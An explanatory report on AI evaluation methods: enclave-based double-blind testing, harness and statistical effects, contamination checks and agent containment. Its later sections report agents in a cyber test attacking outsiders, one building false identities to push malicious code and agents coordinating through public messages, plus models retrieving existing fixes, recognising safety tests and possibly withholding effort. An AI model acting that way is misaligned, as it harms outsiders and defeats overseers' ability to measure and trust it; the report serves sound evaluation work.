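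A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. The source code should therefore be public, and anyone who builds it should get an identical file with the same hash, which is called a reproducible build. The lowest layers of software come from the chip maker and aren't public, so users have to trust the chip maker for those.

The software also has to be trustworthy. If it allowed remote login, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the measurements. An enclave for this purpose therefore needs an operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen. It also needs limits on where its programs can send data.

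Two parties can use such an enclave to compare secrets. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the attestation, sends a balance and receives the answer.

An AI evaluation is harder because each side may also want to hide some of its code. The developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and so can the evaluator's code for marking. Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions are basic operations from public libraries such as PyTorch, like adding two arrays of numbers. None of them can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can be sure that the developer's hidden code won't leak the test questions,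 even without knowing what that code does.

### The double-blind pilot

In 2024 the British AI institute and Anthropic tried an early version with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so the trial put no secrets at risk. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights.

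The first test with real secrets came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit institute for auditing AI, tested it on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

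Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps.

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power. The pilot used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models.
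3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed measurements and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to develop against.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each side reads the other's visible code, checks the proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and gives its approval.
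7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side or sides they chose in advance.

The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

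The pilot tested the procedure more than the model, and Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini. All 30 of them work for organisations that took part, half for Google, but they are open about several ways the pilot fell short of the design.

The most serious problem is that the check on hidden code did not cover some proprietary functions, which nobody outside Google could inspect or put on the approved list. These functions remained because rewriting Gemini to use only functions from public libraries would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it. The evaluators had to trust Google not to leak the prompts through those functions, although the enclave was meant to replace that kind of trust.

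The attestation also depended on Google, whose services signed and verified the report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because the process uses Google's private signing keys. An enclave's protection normally depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against the customer. Google also developed the model under test, so it had more reason to want the prompts than an unrelated cloud company would. Renting the enclave from a different company and having someone else verify the attestation would give stronger protection.

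Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold its weights. All the chips would have to be in enclaves, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next.

Encryption adds a computing overhead of less than 5%, according to an Nvidia article that Trask and colleagues cite. The main bottleneck was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code. Later tests should need less of this work because they can reuse contracts and approved software, but a developer that changes its code for running models will need a new review.

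### What secrecy does not establish

A secret test can still be bad. Running it in an enclave hides any errors in the answer key even from the model's developer, who has the strongest motive to find them.

Hiding the test from the developer can weaken elicitation too. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised after reading an outside audit's report that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather have developers give evaluators more information about the model. This is a sensible compromise, since a developer can explain how to get the best from its model without seeing the questions.

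An enclave also does not show that customers get the tested model. A developer could upload a cautious version for a safety test and sell a more helpful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. This would at least let people compare test reports, although a dishonest developer could put the same identifier on two different models.

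A hash of the weights would be harder to fake. The enclave could publish one during the test, and the developer's commercial service could run in enclaves that report the hash of the weights they use. Customers could then check that the two match. The service might still add different hidden instructions, filters or settings, so the attestation would have to cover those too. The pilot included no such check.

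To find out the most harm a model could do, an evaluator needs to test a version without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The result is useful for judging risk but doesn't describe what an ordinary customer can get, so the evaluator should state which version it tested.

The results can leak secrets as well. Bucknall and colleagues cite work showing that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its architecture. Evaluators want those probabilities because they make scores more precise. The evaluator and the developer therefore have to agree on exactly what leaves the enclave, and the developer may reasonably insist on limiting the number of prompts.

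### Why agents are harder to enclose

The pilot asked a model to respond to prompts, which requires no outside connection. An AI agent may have to search the web, install software or use an online service, and the test questions could leak through any of these connections. A test of 500 questions of 400 characters each is only about 200 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Someone monitoring the connection could easily miss a leak of that size, especially if it were encrypted or spread over many requests.

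An agent can also reveal a task while behaving as it should. If the chemists ask it for the rate of an obscure reaction, it may type the reaction's name into a search engine. A developer that owns the search engine, or has access to its records, could learn the question from the query.

One solution is to put everything the agent needs inside the enclave, such as saved web pages, software packages and imitations of online services. This works well for many programming tasks, but it makes the test less realistic and gives the two sides much more software to review. Other tasks, such as the one in which an agent published an app in Apple's App Store, can't be enclosed at all because the agent has to deal with an outside company.

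Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help control an advanced model during a cybersecurity test. If the model tampered with its harness, weights or restrictions, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the enclave they describe measures the software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator with remote access could alter the program afterwards. Catching a model that altered the program in this way would require repeated checks while the test runs.

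Until there is a safe way to connect an enclave to the internet, evaluators should assume that a developer may see any task that needs a live connection. They can keep reusable secret questions for tests that run entirely inside the enclave, and use each live task only once.

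## Running and scoring tests so that results can be compared

Differences in the harness or the number of attempts can change a score by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. Keeping the questions secret therefore isn't enough to make two scores comparable.

### How the set-up changes a score

When developers report their own results on SWE-bench Verified, the set-up varies between companies and between models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. It turned reasoning on again for Opus 4.6 and averaged the score over 25 trials, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.7, it went back to 5 trials, at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI used only 477 of the tasks.

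Averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise without raising it on average, whereas counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds raises the score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. It will score about 60% if the evaluator averages five attempts, 68% if at least three of the five must be right, and 99% if one is enough. OpenAI reported a mathematics result for its o1 model based on a vote among 64 attempts, and for o3 it used 8.

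The harness affects scores most when testing agents. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness altered GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Scores on plain questions seem less sensitive to the set-up. Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

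An agent's score also depends on how long it may work. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

Even the computer the agent works on can affect the result. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks in ways that tighter limits had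 prevented, such as by installing large software packages.

These effects change some models' scores more than others. Cursor, which makes AI programming software, reran a multilingual version of SWE-bench after cutting off most internet access and hiding the projects' code history. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point and Opus 4.8's fell by 9.1, so models may rank differently under different rules.

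### One common harness or each developer's own

An evaluator that gives every model the same harness can attribute a difference in scores to the models. If each developer supplies its own harness, a model may score higher only because its developer spent more time tuning the harness to the benchmark. But a common harness can understate the ability of a model trained to work with a different one.

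Suppose Model A scores 80% in the common harness and 82% in its developer's own, while Model B scores 76% and 84%. Model A is the better choice for a company that will build its own software around the model, and Model B is better for one that will buy the developer's finished product. Reporting both scores helps both companies choose and shows how much Model B depends on its harness. Answers should be marked the same way in both harnesses.

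Developers' harnesses do not always outperform those built by evaluators. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial programming products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. When METR recalculated its estimates on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of them with Opus 4.5, and Codex did in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

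One possible reason is that people normally supervise these products as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also had to adapt both products to its system, and did not test the version of GPT-5 made for Codex. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that most differences between harnesses could be due to chance. But each harness had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models tested. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops and run out of time.

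METR's and Epoch's results are compatible, because the two organizations used different tasks and Epoch reported the largest differences it found. An evaluator can run both harnesses on a sample of tasks before deciding whether to pay for a second full run.

### A procedure for running a test

Government institutes have begun to agree on how to run automated tests. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published a draft guide called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, added more specific advice for outside evaluators in *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* leaves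 many of the special problems of testing agents to other documents.

Before running a test, the evaluator writes down the questions, prompts, settings, marking rules and planned analysis. Otherwise, it could try several settings and report whichever favoured a particular model. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering such plans and reporting the results.

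The evaluator will still need to adjust the prompt to each model, and should use questions that don't count towards the final score. The network suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the rest and keeping 20–30% for the final test. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning. For the chemists' 500 questions, this split would leave only 100 to 150 for the final test and raise the standard error from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4. The chemists could instead tune on their 100 published samples and keep all 500 secret questions for the final run. Models may have trained on the samples, but the chemists could still use them to detect a confusing prompt.

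**A small pilot can show whether the model is running properly.** Epoch found that some companies hosting open-weight models cut answers short, and that Amazon's service ignored the reasoning-effort setting when Epoch connected through an intermediary. The network therefore advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating large differences. For agents, testers should also use the pilot to set time and memory limits. Terminal-Bench now gives agents ample resources in a trial, then chooses limits that don't affect the final scores.

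**Checking for broken tasks.** *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order, so the defects had distorted estimates of what the agents could do much more than their ranking. An evaluator that finds a broken task should fix or remove it for every model and give the revised test a new version number. It should also decide whether a task is broken without knowing which models passed it, so that it can't favour one of them.

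Evaluators should repeat each run because a model can give different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero. How much repetition helps depends on whether the evaluator wants to know the model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark or on all questions of that kind. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI tests, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

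Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same question. For *n* questions with *r* runs each, the standard error is √(*W*/(*rn*)) for benchmark accuracy and √((*B* + *W*/*r*)/*n*) for generalized accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% on the chemists' test, with *B* = 0.12 and *W* = 0.04. Running each question ten times instead of once would reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 0.9 percentage points to 0.3, but that of generalized accuracy only from 1.8 to 1.6. The chemists should therefore spend their money on new questions if they want to learn how well the model does on reaction rates in general.

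Reading the full transcript of a run can reveal faults that an average score hides, such as refusals, broken tools or misunderstood instructions. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. NIST reports that CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had run it with access. CAISI uses AI models to search long transcripts, and people check what the models flag. The models became more reliable reviewers once CAISI gave them each task's intended solution.

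**Validating the grader.** If a language model marks the answers, people should also mark a representative sample. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%. A grader with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gaps between their scores but keeps their order. If it accepts 25% of another model's wrong answers, perhaps because they sound more confident, an equally good model will score 81%. The evaluator should check the grader separately for each model. It can also use a method called prediction-powered inference to correct the score, by measuring the grader's average error on the sample and subtracting it from the average score on the full test.

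Small organisations may lack the resources to do all of this, and the network has not settled which steps they should prioritise. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute recommends first identifying the decision the results will inform, then running light tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile.

### Comparing two models

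Suppose Model A gets 80% on the chemists' 500 questions and Model B gets 83%, which is 400 correct answers against 415. If the chemists treat the scores as coming from two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500) ≈ 2.45 points.

The 3-point gap is then about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that Model B is better.

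But this calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, which adds uncertainty to each score but not to the difference between them. The chemists can remove this shared variation by comparing the two models' scores on each question.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 385 | 15 |
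| Model A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Only the 45 questions on which the models disagree help tell them apart. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these questions, and the difference in wins would have a standard deviation of √45, or about 6.7. The actual difference is 30 − 15 = 15, or about 2.2 standard deviations. An exact calculation shows that equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for Model B's lead is now about 0.4 to 5.6 points, instead of −1.8 to 7.8.

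Pairing helps more when the models tend to miss the same questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 151 questions, and the gap would again be about 1.2 standard errors. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

A paired test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for differences in the set-up. If Model B had more memory or a longer time limit, its lead could be statistically significant even if the set-up caused it. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluator has documented and matched the configurations. Comparing many models also produces false positives. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would appear to differ.

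### What to publish

For a public benchmark, the evaluator can publish almost everything. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a database that records the prompt, the model's answer and the score for every question. Epoch also shares the code for running and scoring the tests. Visitors must pass a CAPTCHA to read the logs, which makes it harder for automated programs to collect the questions for training data. Anyone can use the logs to look for scoring errors or make a paired comparison.

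Most published results offer far less. Reuel and colleagues, whose Evaluation Cards cover 5,816 models, examined combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. They found that 95.6% lacked the maximum answer length and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For agent benchmarks, every combination lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, such as what it measures and its known limitations.

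Some of these gaps may be less serious than they look. The collection relies partly on results copied from leaderboards, so it may lack a setting that the evaluator published elsewhere. The field that records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained also depends on developers volunteering that information. Still, a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard usually can't tell how to reproduce it.

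When evaluators don't report their settings, it can be impossible to explain why their scores differ. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspected a difference in settings, but said that evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. Epoch has since found that developers' scores on this benchmark generally match independent ones, so the problem may now be smaller for simple tests than for tests of agents.

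Reuel and colleagues also want each score to identify exactly what the evaluator measured. For instance, GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" comes from a 500-question version of the benchmark, and someone could easily mistakenly compare it with a score on the original 5,000 questions.

Publishing results from a secret test requires more caution. A list of which answers were right, even without the questions, would help a developer that had logged its model's answers reconstruct the key. The evaluator can publish the code, the settings, and full transcripts for a few retired questions, and let an outside auditor see the rest. For paired comparisons, it needs to publish only two numbers for each pair of models, such as the 30 and 15 above. These numbers still reveal a little about the test, so the evaluator should publish them only for released models.

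### Containing agents during a test

An agent with realistic tools can affect people outside the test. In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and without the developers' usual filters against hacking, to find out the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was run 43 times, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was run 35 times.

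In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and the institute's security staff noticed them on 28 July because the agent was using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

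UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from the test. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. At the time of its report, the institute could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

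The incident also undermined the measurement. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to use the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Those runs were not independent, so a margin of error calculated as if they were would be too small.

UK AISI is now restricting which parts of the internet its cyber tests can reach, and adding live monitoring that can block actions. It will also check that each task has a solution within the rules. CAISI runs programming tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can install software packages but can visit only approved sites.

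Evaluators also need to check that such barriers work. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's cybersecurity tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Before each run, an evaluator could try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

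Restricting internet access may lower scores, since some agents use it for legitimate work such as reading software documentation. So an evaluator that changes the access rules should retest older models before comparing them with new ones.

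## Checking whether a score has been gamed

Outsiders rarely see a model's training data, so they usually have to infer gaming from how the model behaves. Most checks compare two scores that should be about equal if the first was not gamed. A gap between them can also have other causes, which vary by check and have to be ruled out.

### Fresh twins of a public test

A twin is a new test that matches a public one in subject, format and difficulty. A model that has memorised the public questions will do worse on the twin. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a twin of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and some models scored noticeably lower on it than on GSM8K. Twins this easy are less useful now, because strong models solve nearly all such problems whether or not they have seen them.

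In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically made new versions of harder tests. A language model turned each problem into a template, a program that picks new values for it, and a program that calculates the answer. The team compared 16 models' average scores on the original problems and the new ones. Two of the four tests came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.

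| Test | Difficulty and exposure | Original | Fresh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, very widely copied | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, little used | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely copied | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, widely copied for longer | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models lost points on rewritten versions of both AIME tests. On AIME 2024, MiniMax M2 lost 29 points and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. The result is persuasive because the same kind of rewriting barely lowered scores on Beyond-AIME, a set of hard problems that few people had copied. Experts also solved the rewritten AIME and Beyond-AIME problems and accepted all of them.

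Each AIME test has only 30 problems, however, and Cheng and colleagues' margins of error cover differences between models, not between problems. If a few of the rewritten problems happened to be harder, all the models would lose points. The drop also shows that the models were familiar with the original problems, but not how they became familiar with them. Cheng and colleagues accept that only the training data could confirm contamination.

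MaxxBench creates twins of 89 existing programming tasks by changing their requirements or starting code. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the twins, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The paper compared only these two recent models, so the scores may be lower because the twins are harder.

### A worked example

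Suppose a new model scores 82% on a public test of 1,000 questions and 74% on a fresh twin of the same size. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.82 × 0.18/1000 + 0.74 × 0.26/1000) ≈ 1.84 points.

The 8-point gap is about 4.3 standard errors, far too large to blame on chance. But the twin may be harder than the original. To check, the evaluator tests an older model whose training ended before anyone published the public test. It drops from 61% to 58%. If the twin is 3 points harder for every model, 5 points of the new model's drop remain unexplained. All four scores now contribute to the uncertainty:

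√(0.82 × 0.18/1000 + 0.74 × 0.26/1000 + 0.61 × 0.39/1000 + 0.58 × 0.42/1000) ≈ 2.87 points.

The unexplained drop is therefore only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 10.6 points. This is enough to justify further investigation, but not an accusation of gaming.

Even this assumes that the twin lowers every model's score by the same number of points. On the log-odds scale of item response theory, extra difficulty that lowers one model's score from 61% to 58% would lower another's from 82% to about 80%. The unexplained drop would then be about 6 points, or 2.4 standard errors. Evaluators should choose the scale before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever one supports their suspicion.

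The evaluator can most easily get further evidence from the results it already has. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison can remove some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.4 between their results, the 5 points would be about 2.2 standard errors. Writing more twin questions would help only up to a point, because the uncertainty from the 1,000 public questions would remain. Even with unlimited twin questions, 5 points would be at most about 2.5 standard errors. Testing ten older models instead of one would help about as much, if their errors were unrelated.

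Checking which questions account for the extra correct answers would give stronger evidence of whether the score was gamed. A five-point gain on 1,000 questions is 50 more correct answers. Suppose 200 of the public questions have copies elsewhere on the web. If all 50 extra answers were among those 200, the model would score 25 points higher on them than its other results predict, a gap that would be easy to detect. The older model's results on the same questions would show whether they were just easier. The developer could check more directly by searching its training data for the test questions, or by testing a version of the model trained without the public test.

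### Rewording questions and changing the rules

Rewording public questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU, replacing direct wording with indirect references. Six models' accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The law and ethics figures rest on very few questions, since the 100 questions cover six subjects, an average of about 17 each.

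Indirect wording can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it. A fairer check would be to reword some unpublished questions in the same way and see whether scores on those fall as much. Rewording can also miss contamination, because a model that has learned the meaning of a question in training, and not just its exact wording, can still answer the reworded version.

Changing a task's correct answer gives clearer evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes how auditors at R40 Research edited a task to contradict a rule found only in the benchmark's hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden rule. Extra difficulty can't easily explain this, because nobody had given the model that rule.

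*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also asked models to list their instructions for 66 tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists appeared to include hidden rules on 34 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. A capable model may be able to guess the rules on those 6, so an evaluator needs a baseline of this kind before treating a match as proof.

### Before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training data ends. *Test of Time* (2025) describes a common check based on this, which compares scores on questions published before and after the developer's stated training cutoff.

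Suppose a model whose training data ends in January scores 75% on earlier questions and 66% on later ones. The later questions may be harder, so the evaluator should also test a model whose training data ends in July. If seeing the earlier questions in training caused the drop, the second model's score should fall on questions from after July. If both models' scores fall on questions from after January, the later questions are probably harder.

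A model's stated training cutoff may be wrong, or may not cover later stages of training. New questions can also repeat old ones, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that recent publication alone does not show that a test is clean. Cheng and colleagues suggest combining the date check with twins, which are fresh versions of existing problems. An evaluator would make twins for one problem set published after every model's cutoff and one published long before. If familiarity explains the AIME results, scores should drop from the originals to the twins only in the older set.

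### Signs of memorised text

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so an evaluator can look for test questions that the model predicts unusually well. This hardly works for single questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a study of models with up to 12 billion parameters in which such methods did barely better than chance. It also cites a program that separated "seen" from "unseen" texts without using the model, because the two groups came from different periods. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods using only a model's written answers also did poorly, flagging unseen passages about as often as seen ones.

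Pooling many questions works much better. Suppose training on a question raises a model's predictability score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. An evaluator comparing the scores of one seen and one unseen question would correctly pick the seen one only about 53% of the time. But with 2,000 of each, the difference between the two averages would be about 3.2 standard errors. The two groups must be alike in every other way, which is easiest to ensure by randomly dividing one pool of questions before publishing any.

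Evaluators can also test whether a model has learned the order of a benchmark's questions. In most benchmarks the order is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should predict the published order no better than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2023. If the model wasn't trained on the file, there is only a 1% chance that it will assign the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. The test requires probabilities for long texts, which many commercial services don't provide, and it misses questions that were in the training data in a different order.

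Verbatim recitation, like that of Baidu's base model, is stronger evidence, especially when the prompt contained none of the recited text. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that recitation is weak evidence on WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model shown one sentence can write its partner without having seen it before. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of the test, including two that recited little else.

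Giving a model half a question and asking for the rest is a less reliable check. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a paper on errors in such tests, cites Liu and colleagues, who argue that models may complete text verbatim without having explicitly trained on it.

None of these methods can prove that a score has not been gamed. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) found that most standard detectors can fall to near chance on models trained to reason at length. An evaluator should therefore report a negative result as "no evidence found" and name the method used.

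### Public and hidden questions

The chemists from the earlier example published 100 sample questions and kept 500 secret. If a model scores 90% on the samples and 80% on the secret questions, the gap is about 2.9 standard errors. The comparison is fair only if the chemists chose the samples at random. If they picked clear, simple questions to illustrate the test, every model will do better on them, even without gaming.

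*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, found a gap in the other direction. Its 28 models averaged 68.3% on the 30 public questions and 72.0% on the 112 hidden ones. The paper rightly warns that this comparison is not a test of contamination. If the public questions are 8 points harder and contamination adds 4 points to the public score, a contaminated model will still score 4 points lower on them. The comparison also fails if the hidden questions have leaked, because both scores will then be too high and the gap will disappear.

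### Reading the record of a run

An agent can find an answer during the test even if the answer wasn't in its training data. Evaluators can detect this by reading the transcript. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an agent that Cursor built to audit runs of SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out.

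The model may have been able to write some of the fixes it looked up, so it might have solved more than the other 37% by itself. To measure how much the lookups affected the score, an evaluator has to block the sources and rerun the test, as Cursor did with the multilingual version of SWE-bench.

### Testing the model on sale

A developer could pass all these checks while submitting one model and selling another. To detect a switch, the evaluator can buy access as an ordinary customer, preferably through an account the developer won't recognise, and test the commercial service alongside the submitted model. The evaluator should use the same harness for both, with new questions because the developer may have logged the old ones.

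A lower score on the commercial service may have an innocent cause, such as a safety filter, a cheaper default setting or an update since the original test. But if the version customers get performs worse than the one tested, the published score doesn't describe the product, and the evaluator can report that without identifying the cause or alleging a motive.

### The Volkswagen case

Gasser and colleagues compare AI testing to the Volkswagen emissions case, from which car regulators learned the value of testing outside the laboratory. In a standard emissions test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and the exhaust controls worked fully only during the test.

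The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving did not by itself push a diesel car so far over it. The BMW served the same purpose as the older model in the worked example.

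The measurements, published in May 2014, did not prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that December. California's regulator then tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted to installing the cheating software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the emissions at up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

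The European Union had been working on road tests since 2011, and the scandal hastened their adoption. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test on public roads as well as a more realistic laboratory test. Two years later, the road test applied to all new cars. On the road, cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.43 times. Since September 2020, member states have also had to check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market each year. AI evaluators have no comparable duty to retest models after release.

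### When models recognise a test

AI models can recognise tests without special software like Volkswagen's. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models by asking each whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each of the three families of proprietary models, the newest model did best. Models have improved since, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do.

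The result depends partly on who wrote the transcripts. Models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in judgements. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. Their sample of real use also came from public sources, which may not resemble a developer's traffic.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether models notice a test unprompted and act on it, which is different from recognising one when asked. However, they cite research in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports on tests by Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory, using fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation. Neo Research found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised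 the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did so in 39%. Such scenarios may be easier to recognise as tests than ordinary tasks are.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or may have held back. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model cannot solve a new problem without the ability to do so. The evaluator should treat a low score as the minimum the model can do and look for signs of withheld effort, such as failures on easy questions from a model that answers harder ones correctly.

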